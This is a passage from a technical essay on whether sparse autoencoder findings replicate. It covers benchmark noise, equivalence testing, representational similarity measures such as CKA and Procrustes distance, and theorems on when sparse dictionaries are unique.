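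The fourth grade, equal predictions of the effects of interventions, concerns causes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the RAVEL test, in which researchers try to use latents to change what a model predicts about one entity without affecting related ones. Even at this grade, two descriptions can score the same because both are wrong. In the first-axis example, the encoders can ignore the other two coordinates, since these were always zero in training. If someone pushes an activation along the second axis, neither reconstruction changes, and both SAEs miss any effect of the push on later layers. Researchers therefore need to know how good the shared score is, including whether random dictionaries would score as well. The same holds for circuits, where a match with the network's behaviour is called faithfulness.

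### Inputs nobody has tried

The main objection to the same-predictions standard is that two descriptions can agree on every input in the test and disagree on the next one. "Doctor" and "male" were equally accurate labels for a neuron until the inputs included a man who was not a doctor. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) shows that whole models can differ in this way. Its method trains several models that perform similarly on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. The more such models one can train, the further the task is from having a unique solution. SAEs can have trouble with unfamiliar data too. Braun and colleagues cite an experiment in which features from an SAE trained on texts of one length failed to generalise to longer texts.

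Supporters can reply that X and I should include such cases. The test can include longer texts, other languages, men who are not doctors and deliberate changes to the activations. This is a good reply, because researchers can run a network on almost any text they can write. But adding cases cannot establish claims about every possible input, such as Olah's "a model will never lie", which need a proof like the algebra that links A and B at every point.

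Some intervention tests are also noisy. Chanin ran a standard set of tests five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the tests' random seeds, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
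| RAVEL, causal effect | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last test, researchers switch off the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and check whether that probe loses more accuracy than probes for other classes. When they switched off 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin advises against using this test to evaluate SAEs.

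### When no difference turns up

Suppose two SAEs score 0.094 and 0.030 on targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents. One score is about three times the other, but an ordinary significance test finds no difference because the gap of 0.064 is below the test's threshold of 0.083. The test may be too weak to detect a difference. Similarly, when Breiman simulated data with seven variables and a controlled departure from linearity, standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the departure was extreme.

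An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two things are the same.

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter for the intended use.
2. Assume that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other.
3. Test each direction separately, usually at the 5 percent level, and declare equivalence only if the data rule out both.

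The third step amounts to checking that a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. Suppose δ is 0.02, each SAE has one run, and the noise is what Chanin measured. For probing with five latents, the interval extends about 0.006 on either side of the observed difference. If the scores differ by 0.005, the interval runs from −0.001 to 0.011, and the SAEs are equivalent within the margin. If they differ by 0.010, it runs from 0.004 to 0.016, so the difference is real but too small to matter. For targeted probe perturbation, the interval extends about 0.063 on either side, so even identical scores would be inconclusive.

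Researchers should set the margin according to the intended use. If the test is too noisy for that margin, they need more runs or a better test. They should not widen the margin to 0.083, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect, because an SAE with a true score of 0.02 would then count as equivalent to one with a true score of 0.094.

These intervals cover only the noise in the tests. A claim about a training method also has to allow for differences between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of an SAE with three seeds each, and on several tests a different variant scored best with each seed.

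Small differences can also add up over a series of repetitions. With a margin of 0.02, a second SAE could score 0.015 below the first, and a third 0.015 below the second. Given precise enough measurements, each would pass when compared with the one before it, even though the third scores 0.03 below the first. Researchers should therefore compare every new analysis with the original.

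## The case for requiring the same geometry, and the measures that test it

Dictionary B failed the same-units standard only because its axes point in different directions from A's. Supporters of the same-geometry standard treat the arrangement of the inputs, which A and B share, as the finding. They first specify which transformations count as harmless, such as rotations, and then check whether everything those transformations preserve has replicated.

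Whether two representations count as having the same geometry depends on which transformations between them are allowed. A permutation only reorders the units. A rotation or reflection mixes the units but preserves every distance and angle. An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the space. It preserves whatever a linear readout can compute, but inputs that were close may end up far apart. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) allows even more. Its strict definition counts two representations as similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks, so it allows any invertible transformation, however much it distorts the space. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, had already rejected a related measure, mutual information, because in a network whose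 layers are all invertible, every layer carries the same information, and the first and last would count as alike.

### Why the geometry might return

Kornblith and colleagues think that a similarity measure should give the same result when activations are rotated, but not when they are stretched, partly because of how networks learn. If the initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, rotating a layer's activations does not change which paths training is likely to take, so there is little reason to expect two runs to end up with the same axes. Stretching does affect training. In linear models, for example, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

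They also had evidence from trained networks. They plotted photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, along the two directions of greatest variance in one layer. A second network with different initial weights gave a similar plot. Distances between images depend mostly on such high-variance directions, so the distances were similar too. Single neurons are much less consistent. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared language models with two different architectures and found that fewer than 15 percent of neurons had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.4, though SAE latents matched far better.

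The argument from training does not apply to SAEs, because a sparsity penalty favours some axes over others. With two SAEs for the same network, researchers also have to choose whether to compare the reconstructions or the codes. If both SAEs reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, their reconstructions must have almost the same geometry, so comparing them adds no information beyond the reconstruction errors. Comparing the codes does test whether the SAEs share a geometry, because the codes of two accurate SAEs can place the same inputs at different distances from each other.

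### Five ways to compare representations

All five methods start by running the same n inputs through both networks, or both SAEs. The results form two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean before comparing the tables.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair and p is the number of columns in the narrower table, a common summary is

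R²(CCA) = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p.

CCA's weights can undo any stretch or skew, so its score is the same after any invertible linear map. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure with this property becomes useless when there are too few inputs. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 entries, so with 769 passages or fewer, weighted sums of a table's 768 columns can normally match any pattern of values across the passages. CCA then gives a perfect score even if one table contains random numbers. Two variants, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), discard or give less weight to directions that account for little of the activity. This makes them more robust, but some invertible linear maps now change their scores.

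Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, people and species. They calculate how much each system's responses differ for every pair of inputs, then correlate the two systems' lists of dissimilarities, often by rank. This doesn't require matching one system's units to the other's. For three passages that are only French, only legal and only full of digits, all three Euclidean distances are √2 in both A and B. With Euclidean distances, RSA ignores rotations and uniform scaling. With another common measure, one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, reversing the sign of a single unit can change the result.

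Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that one gets the same number by tabulating the dot products between inputs in each network and comparing the two tables, which makes CKA a close relative of RSA.

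We can apply CKA to A and B using one passage for each of the eight combinations of French, legal and digits. After centring, every entry in A's table is 1/2 or −1/2, so XᵀX has 2s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries of YᵀX are twice the cosines between the two dictionaries' directions. Six of them are 4/3 in absolute value and three are 2/3, so their squares add up to 12. Each of the two factors in the denominator is 2√3, so their product is also 12. CKA is therefore 1, although A and B share no latents.

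CKA also distinguishes B from dictionary C, which had the same PW-MCC with A but could not represent digits. If C's codes are also dot products, C's CKA with A is 3/√15, or about 0.77.

Two SAEs' codes can have a low CKA even when neither SAE has lost information. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the larger SAE's codes place all nine pictures equally far apart, while the small SAE's codes place pictures that share a colour or a shape closer together. Both SAEs can reconstruct every picture, so they pass the same-predictions standard, but they fail the same-geometry standard because the CKA between their codes is 0.71.

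Procrustes distance measures what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection R:

P(X, Y) = min over R of ‖X − YR‖.

For A and B, the best R undoes the 60-degree turn, so the distance is 0. Researchers often scale both tables to size 1 first, which puts the squared distance between 0 and 2. If the tables have different widths, researchers can pad the narrower one with columns of zeros.

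Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers connect the early layers of the first network to the later layers of the second with a small new layer, train only that layer, and compare the combined network's accuracy with the original's. A linear stitching layer can learn to undo any invertible linear map. A more powerful layer might learn to do the task itself, and then success would be weak evidence of similarity. Researchers can also fit the connecting matrix by least squares, without training on the task. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes how to use the quality of that fit as a similarity score.

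| Measure | Ignores permutation | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RSA, Euclidean distances compared by rank | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | if researchers normalise first | no |
| Stitching with a linear layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

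### A near-perfect score without the label

CKA can be almost 1 when one representation lacks the very property that a researcher cares about. Let X have two independent dimensions. The first has variance 100. The second is 1 for French passages and −1 for all others, with equal numbers of each, so its variance is 1. Y has only the first dimension. The number of inputs cancels out, which leaves

CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995.

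A linear classifier can identify French passages from X without error. From Y, no classifier can do better than guessing.

The score is so high because CKA squares the variances, which gives the first dimension 10,000 times the weight of the second. Procrustes distance is more sensitive. Its squared value after normalisation is about 0.01 out of a possible 2. That is 0.005 of the scale, roughly a hundred times CKA's gap of 0.00005 from a perfect score, though most people would still call it small. Rescaling both dimensions to variance 1 first would lower CKA to 0.71, but on real data it would also magnify directions that contain only noise.

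CKA can just as easily be low when two representations carry the same information. Give Y both dimensions but swap their variances, so that the French dimension has variance 100 and the other has variance 1. X and Y then determine each other exactly, and any linear classifier for one has a counterpart for the other, but their CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves in general that a CKA close to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes error and accurate linear prediction of one representation from the other, but that perfect linear prediction is compatible with a CKA arbitrarily close to 0. The guarantee is about variance, however, so it can hold even when the prediction misses the label. In the first example, Y predicts 99 percent of X's variance, and the missing 1 percent is the label.

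### Tests on trained networks

To test the measures, researchers need cases where they already know which representations are similar. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different initial weights. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the layer a measure rated most similar in another copy was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA matched the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for linear regression, 11.1 percent for PWCCA, and 1.4 and 10.6 percent for two versions of CCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, where every measure did reasonably well. A measure could match layers by depth and still miss a small change that matters.

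Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) looked for that failure in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted directions one after another from the last layer of BERT, Google's language model, starting with those of lowest variance, and tracked how well a linear probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once the measured distance between the damaged layer and the original exceeded the distance between the original and the same layer in a BERT model with another seed.

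| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe started at 80 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. CKA missed most of the damage, much as it missed the French label above. PWCCA was instead too sensitive to the seed. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the first model.

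Ding and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a good measure should ignore the seed. They compared 100 BERT models that differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The models did about equally well on familiar kinds of sentences, but their accuracy on one unfamiliar kind ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Pairs of models whose activations on familiar sentences were further apart tended to differ more in that accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57, so some of the variation between seeds mattered. On two harder tests, where the seed for the main training stage also varied, no correlation exceeded 0.25.

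CKA can also drop when little that matters has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) recorded an image network's activations for 10,000 photographs, then moved the activations for one class away from the others in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving the activations for a single photograph far enough had a similar effect. As the distance grows, the displacement dominates the dot products, and CKA comes to depend only on how well the original activations separate the moved points from the rest. Their formula implies that moving one typical point out of 10,000 far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001 if the effective dimensionality is 100.

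Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to produce whatever CKA values they chose, including a chart of similarities between layers that looked like a Christmas tree. The network's accuracy was 85.9 percent at first, 85.5 percent after they raised the similarity between all its layers, and 85.4 percent after they lowered it. Such networks are unlikely to arise by accident, but they show that networks with nearly the same accuracy can have very different CKA values. A more ordinary problem is that early layers of a trained network had high CKA with those of an untrained one, though their filters looked completely different. One likely reason is that early layers preserve much of the structure of the images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) mentions a correction that uses regression to remove the influence of the inputs.

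*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in what networks predict. The other four use networks that should differ because of how the researchers trained them, or layers at different depths. In the shortcut test, for example, some networks learned from data with an added clue that revealed the answer, and a good measure should group the networks by how much they could rely on that clue. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image network, on photographs.

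| Measure | Tracks differences in predictions (BERT / ResNet18) | Groups networks by shortcut (BERT / ResNet18) | Tracks distance between layers (BERT / ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.11 |

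The middle column gives the area under a precision-recall curve, and the others give rank correlations. In every column, 1 is the best possible score. The shortcut test is the closest to a direct test of whether two networks use the same features. All four measures score almost perfectly on it for ResNet18 and poorly for BERT, so success in one field is weak evidence that a measure will work in another. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Scores also depend on how the data is prepared. In the test of distinguishing BERT models trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, Procrustes distance scored 0.49 with normalisation and 0.86 without it.

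Newer measures have not settled the matter. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested several on the same benchmark and reports that their performance depends heavily on the task. In one set of eight correlations with differences in predictions, a new variant of CKA beat the original in five and lost in three.

According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), CKA depends on the ratio of units to inputs and can be high even when the representations are unrelated. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with n rows (inputs) and p columns (units), CKA is about p/(n + p). At GPT-2 small's width of 768, that is 0.88 for 100 passages, 0.5 for 768 and 0.07 for 10,000. A CKA of 0.8 on 100 passages would therefore be no evidence of replication. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends calibrating scores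 against such a null baseline, the score a measure gives for unrelated representations.

### What similar geometry implies for decoding

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect these measures to what a linear readout can recover. They choose a target z with one number for each input, such as whether the passage is French. They find the best linear readout of z from X and the best one from Y, penalising the size of either the weights or the outputs. They take the dot product of the two sets of outputs and average it over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With a penalty on the weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA. With a penalty on the outputs, the result is the mean squared correlation from CCA.

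With the penalty that corresponds to CKA, the readout from X is proportional to XXᵀz, so a dimension with a hundred times the variance produces a hundred times the output. In the counterexample, X and Y give matching readouts when the target is the first dimension, but when the target is the French label, X's readout follows the label and Y's is zero. CKA averages over both kinds of target and gives the first kind 10,000 times the weight, so the difference on the French label barely affects the score.

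A CKA score is an average over arbitrary targets, so it supports claims about what information two representations generally make available, but not a specific claim such as that both represent French. Harvey and colleagues mention fixed sets of targets as a possible next step. A fixed target is clearly better for a finding about a named property, and in practice using one amounts to training a probe for that property on each representation.

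They also prove that Procrustes distance is the stricter measure. When the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations is small, the average difference between their readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only if the difference between the representations is concentrated in a few dimensions. For example, if the squared Procrustes distance is 0.5, a quarter of its maximum, and the difference is spread over about two dimensions, the average squared difference between readouts lies between 0.125 and 0.875. If the difference is spread over 100 dimensions, the range is 0.0025 to 0.0175. Many small differences can add up to a clear change in shape that hardly affects the average readout.

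Matching readouts also do not show that the units match, since linear readouts agreed for A and B too. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of similarity analysis in neuroscience, where two populations of neurons can support the same decoding even if they encode stimuli differently.

### Do similar predictions imply similar geometry?

If two networks that made the same predictions always had the same geometry, researchers would need to test only the predictions. In one special case, identical predictions do guarantee the same geometry, but only up to an invertible linear map. A language model typically gives token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last layer's activation vector for input x and g(y) is a learned vector for the token. Suppose two such models have equally many dimensions and give identical probabilities for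 every input and token, and that the vectors in one of the models span the whole space. Then f(x) = Af′(x) for some invertible matrix A, where f belongs to one model and f′ to the other. But A can stretch the space as well as rotate it, as in the example with swapped variances, so even models with identical predictions can have a CKA near 0.

Real models never agree exactly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that near-agreement guarantees much less than exact agreement does. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. In two dimensions, the construction they use in the proof resembles a wheel.

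1. Place the vectors for the possible answers around the wheel like spokes, with a cluster of inputs near each spoke.
2. Build a second model with the same spokes and clusters in a different order, so that different answers are neighbours.
3. Lengthen all the spokes. Both models become more certain of the same correct answer, and they disagree only about answers that both consider very unlikely.

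As the spokes grew from length 3 to length 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The clusters stayed where they were, and the mean canonical correlation between the two models never rose above 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The researchers had also limited the last layer to two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

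They then define a stricter distance between predictions, based on log-probabilities, so that disagreements about unlikely answers count too. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their measure of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. With 768 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 networks' representations had only two dimensions, but the networks were still too far apart for the bound to apply. The theorem also covers only the last layer, while SAE researchers mostly study earlier ones.

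*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler distance, the typical difference between the two models' logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(y) before they are converted to probabilities. A small logit distance guarantees that the last layers are nearly linear transformations of each other. KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no probability falls below some minimum τ, but it only guarantees that the squared distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

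The difference matters in distillation, where developers train a "student" network to copy a "teacher". The usual method minimises KL divergence. In experiments on artificial data and images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved more of those concepts.

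## Is there one correct dictionary to find?

The same-units standard makes sense only if a layer's activations have one correct dictionary. In that case, two runs that return different latents cannot both have found it. If there are many correct dictionaries, runs can disagree without anything having gone wrong, and researchers have to compare predictions or geometry instead. Reconstruction error cannot settle whether there is only one, because dictionaries A and B both reconstruct every point, so people who believe in a unique dictionary rely on sparsity.

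### What sparsity can decide

Suppose every passage is only French, only legal or only full of digits, so all the data lie on A's axes. The point (1, 0, 0) has the code (1, 0, 0) in A and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) in B. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1 in A and 5/3 in B, and points on the other two axes give the same totals. A sparsity penalty therefore selects A. If the data lay along b₁, b₂ and b₃ instead, it would select B by the same margin.

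Now suppose the data are spread evenly in all directions. For a random point at distance 1 from the origin, each coordinate has an average absolute value of 1/2, whichever perpendicular axes we use. The absolute values of the three coordinates therefore add up to 3/2 on average in both dictionaries, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either one. Whether there is a best dictionary depends on the data as well as on the training method.

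Passages with two properties fall in between. The point (1, 1, 0), which is equally French and legal, has the code (1, 1, 0) in A and (1/3, 4/3, 1/3) in B. A uses two latents and B uses three, but the activations sum to 2 in both. A penalty on the number of active latents would favour A, but the sum that researchers penalise instead is the same for both.

### When sparse data have only one dictionary

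A and B have as many directions as dimensions, so each gives every point exactly one code. SAEs usually have far more directions than dimensions, so a point can have several codes. For example, in the plane with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the point (1, 1) can be coded as (1, 1, 0) or as (0, 0, √2). If only one latent may be active, only the second code is allowed.

The spark condition generalises this. As Song and colleagues define it, a dictionary D meets the condition at sparsity k if two different codes with at most k active latents each never produce the same point. Equivalently, no set of 2k or fewer columns is linearly dependent. The three directions in the plane meet it for k = 1 but not for k = 2. An SAE for GPT-2 small could in principle meet it for k up to 384, half the number of dimensions and far more active latents than researchers usually allow. The condition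 is hard to check, however. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing a dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in general.

The spark condition makes the codes unique once the dictionary is fixed. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) give conditions under which the dictionary is unique too. If those conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data with sparse enough codes must recover the original dictionary and codes, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the dictionary elements.

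1. Let every passage have exactly two of the three properties, in varying strengths. The data then lie on three planes: French–legal, French–digits and legal–digits.
2. Let a second dictionary also have three latents and use at most two per passage. It can only reconstruct points on its own three planes. If there are enough points on the French–legal plane, several of them must share one of the second dictionary's planes, so the two planes are the same.
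3. The French–legal and French–digits planes meet only along the French axis. Two of the second dictionary's planes must therefore meet there as well, and they can only meet along a latent they share. The second dictionary contains the French direction.

B fails at the second step, because most points on the French–legal plane need all three of its latents.

Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs. Two of these SAEs must have the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if they meet three requirements. Every code must have exactly k active latents, which TopK guarantees. Reconstruction error must be close to zero. Decoding a sparse code and then encoding the result must return the original code, which implies the spark condition. Researchers can check the last two requirements approximately.

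Researchers cannot check the theorem's assumption that the data include a "witness set" of points generated by suitable codes. For a dictionary with m latents, the theorem uses k × C(m, k)² points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. That is 940,800 points with 16 latents and k = 3, and more than 10¹⁹⁴ with 4,096 latents and k = 40. This many points are sufficient but not necessary, and in one of Song and colleagues' tests, SAEs with 16 latents came close to the right answer with only 50,000. The theorem does not guarantee that result, though, and Song and colleagues describe high agreement on real activations as empirical evidence of consistency, not proof that the dictionary is unique.

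### Unique dictionaries, unique codes and small errors

Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary can have unstable codes, using a dictionary with four directions in one plane. This dictionary breaks the spark condition for k = 2, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. They prove only that such dictionaries exist, not that SAEs learn them.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique. The central one is a version of the restricted isometry property, which requires

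(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for sparse codes z and some δ below 1. In words, decoding a code must roughly preserve its length. For a pair of latents, the smallest possible δ is the absolute cosine between their directions, so two nearly parallel latents that fire together are a problem. Four directions in a plane fail outright, because some nonzero code adds up to the zero vector. The spark condition ensures that different codes give different points. The isometry condition also ensures that very different codes give points that are well apart, which matters once reconstructions contain errors.

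The usual version of this property must hold for every combination of latents, which nobody can check in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the set of latents active on either of two actual inputs. They also assume that, for each latent, there are two inputs that share it and no other latent, and that among inputs with the same active latents, the strengths vary in every dimension. As in the example with planes, their proof matches sets of active latents between the two SAEs and identifies single latents from where those sets overlap. The remaining differences between the dictionaries, and between the codes, shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

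After a conference accepted the paper, the researchers translated the proof, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They found that their assumption about varying strengths was too weak, because the proof needed a varied batch of inputs that shared their active latents in the second SAE as well as in the first. The proof works with a stronger assumption, and the conclusion stands.

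The theorem's limit on error is harder to meet. With 40 active latents and activations scaled to length 1, the error can be no more than about 0.007 on any input, even if every other constant is as favourable as possible. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.41, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Nelson and colleagues also do not claim that their condition recovers the true features, or that it holds for inputs unlike the training data.

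### Tests with a known answer

In synthetic tests, researchers choose the true features, so they can check whether an SAE finds them. Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and made each data point from three of them. They scored each SAE by the average cosine similarity between the true directions and their matched latents, and compared runs with the same measure (PW-MCC). In two further tests, each data point combined eight features, and the dictionary was the wrong size.

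| Type of SAE | True features | Latents | Recovery of true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about the same |
| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | about the same |
| TopK | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first row matches what the theory predicts, since the TopK SAE had the right number of latents and the right k. The standard SAE reached 0.72 during training and then got worse, so it isn't clear that more training would have helped.

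The third row is the test with twice as many latents as true features, where runs disagreed because each feature had several good matches. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. Although there was one correct dictionary and every run came close to containing it, a strict comparison of all the latents would still show substantial disagreement. In the last row, the score of 0.75 covers only the 80 features that had a partner and leaves out the 720 that had none.

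Even when a unique answer exists, training may not find it. Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless data in 768 dimensions from 4,096 features whose strengths could be positive or negative. Ordinary TopK SAEs of the right size reached an agreement of only 0.61 on the dictionary, which corresponds to an angle of more than 50 degrees between matched directions. One reason is that these SAEs allow only positive activations, so one latent cannot represent both signs of a feature. When the researchers allowed negative activations, agreement rose to 0.94.

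The codes were still unstable. After matching, the sets of latents that two SAEs activated on the same input had an overlap of only 0.49 (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either). A slower sparse-coding algorithm, run on the same dictionaries, raised the overlap to 0.91. The dictionaries were good enough, but the SAEs' encoders, which calculate the whole code in one step, could not find the best codes. An encoder with five steps, trained together with a penalty that favours the isometry condition, raised the overlap to 0.997 and dictionary agreement to 0.999. Two runs may therefore disagree because of the encoder, even when there is one right answer.

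### What is different about language models

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that most uniqueness results assume a particular sparse process generated the data. In a language model, nobody knows how many features there are, how many are active on a token, or whether activations are sums of fixed directions.

A wrong guess about the number of active features can make the correct dictionary have a higher error than an incorrect one. Suppose that a third of passages are only French, a third only legal and a third both, at the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that an SAE has two latents but may use only one per passage. With the correct directions, the squared error is 1 on passages that are both and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1/3. If (1, 1)/√2 replaces the "legal" direction, the error on passages that are both falls to 0, the error on legal passages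 rises to 1/2, and the average drops to 1/6.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in a larger synthetic test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. When they allowed only five active latents, an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88, while a trained SAE with mixed directions had 2.73. They prove that when an SAE is allowed too few active latents, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum, so training leads away from it even if it starts there. Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign, so a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature.

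The best dictionary for a given training objective may be unique and still wrong, which is a problem for the same-units standard. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. Correcting the number late in training may not be enough. SAEs that started with two active latents and ended with the correct 11 still had many wrong directions, while SAEs that started with 20 recovered.

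Features also differ greatly in how often they occur. Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 80 latents on 800 features split into ten groups of 80, with some groups more common than others. By their fitted formula, a group that occurred ten times as often as another got about 22 times as many latents. One SAE can therefore have more latents than it needs for common features, where selection ambiguity arises, and too few for rare ones, where whole features go missing. Even for one SAE, there may be no single answer to whether "the dictionary" is unique.

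### What changes when the dictionary grows

If there were one correct dictionary, a large enough SAE should learn it, and a still larger one should add little. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching.

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine is below 0.7, call the latent novel. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent.
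2. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE. Its error tends to fall, so these latents carry information that it lacked.
3. Adding a reconstruction latent tends to raise the error, because the SAE then represents the same thing twice. Remove the similar latents first, and swap the new ones in.

The smallest SAE had 768 latents, and the second smallest had 1,536, of which 657 were novel compared with the smallest. On inputs where the novel latent for "make sure" fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. By repeating the steps, Leask and colleagues could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, with error falling on average at each stage. This is good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete, but it does not rule out a complete dictionary at some larger size.

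They argue against that possibility by noting that some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once. A larger dictionary can be sparser but less fundamental. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the nine combinations are sparser than the six original latents. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with the six latents and √2, about 1.41, with the nine.

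To look for such combinations in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It rewrote each of 49,152 directions as a combination of about four "meta-latents" from a set of 2,304. The meta-latents for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, Ireland and words that start with R, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

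These breakdowns are clearly meaningful, but that does not make the parts more basic than the whole. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" was left unexplained. A's French direction is a weighted sum of B's three directions, but b₁ is in turn a weighted sum of A's directions. Being able to write a direction as a sum of others, even a short sum, does not show which of them the network uses.

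### Features that stay as the dictionary grows

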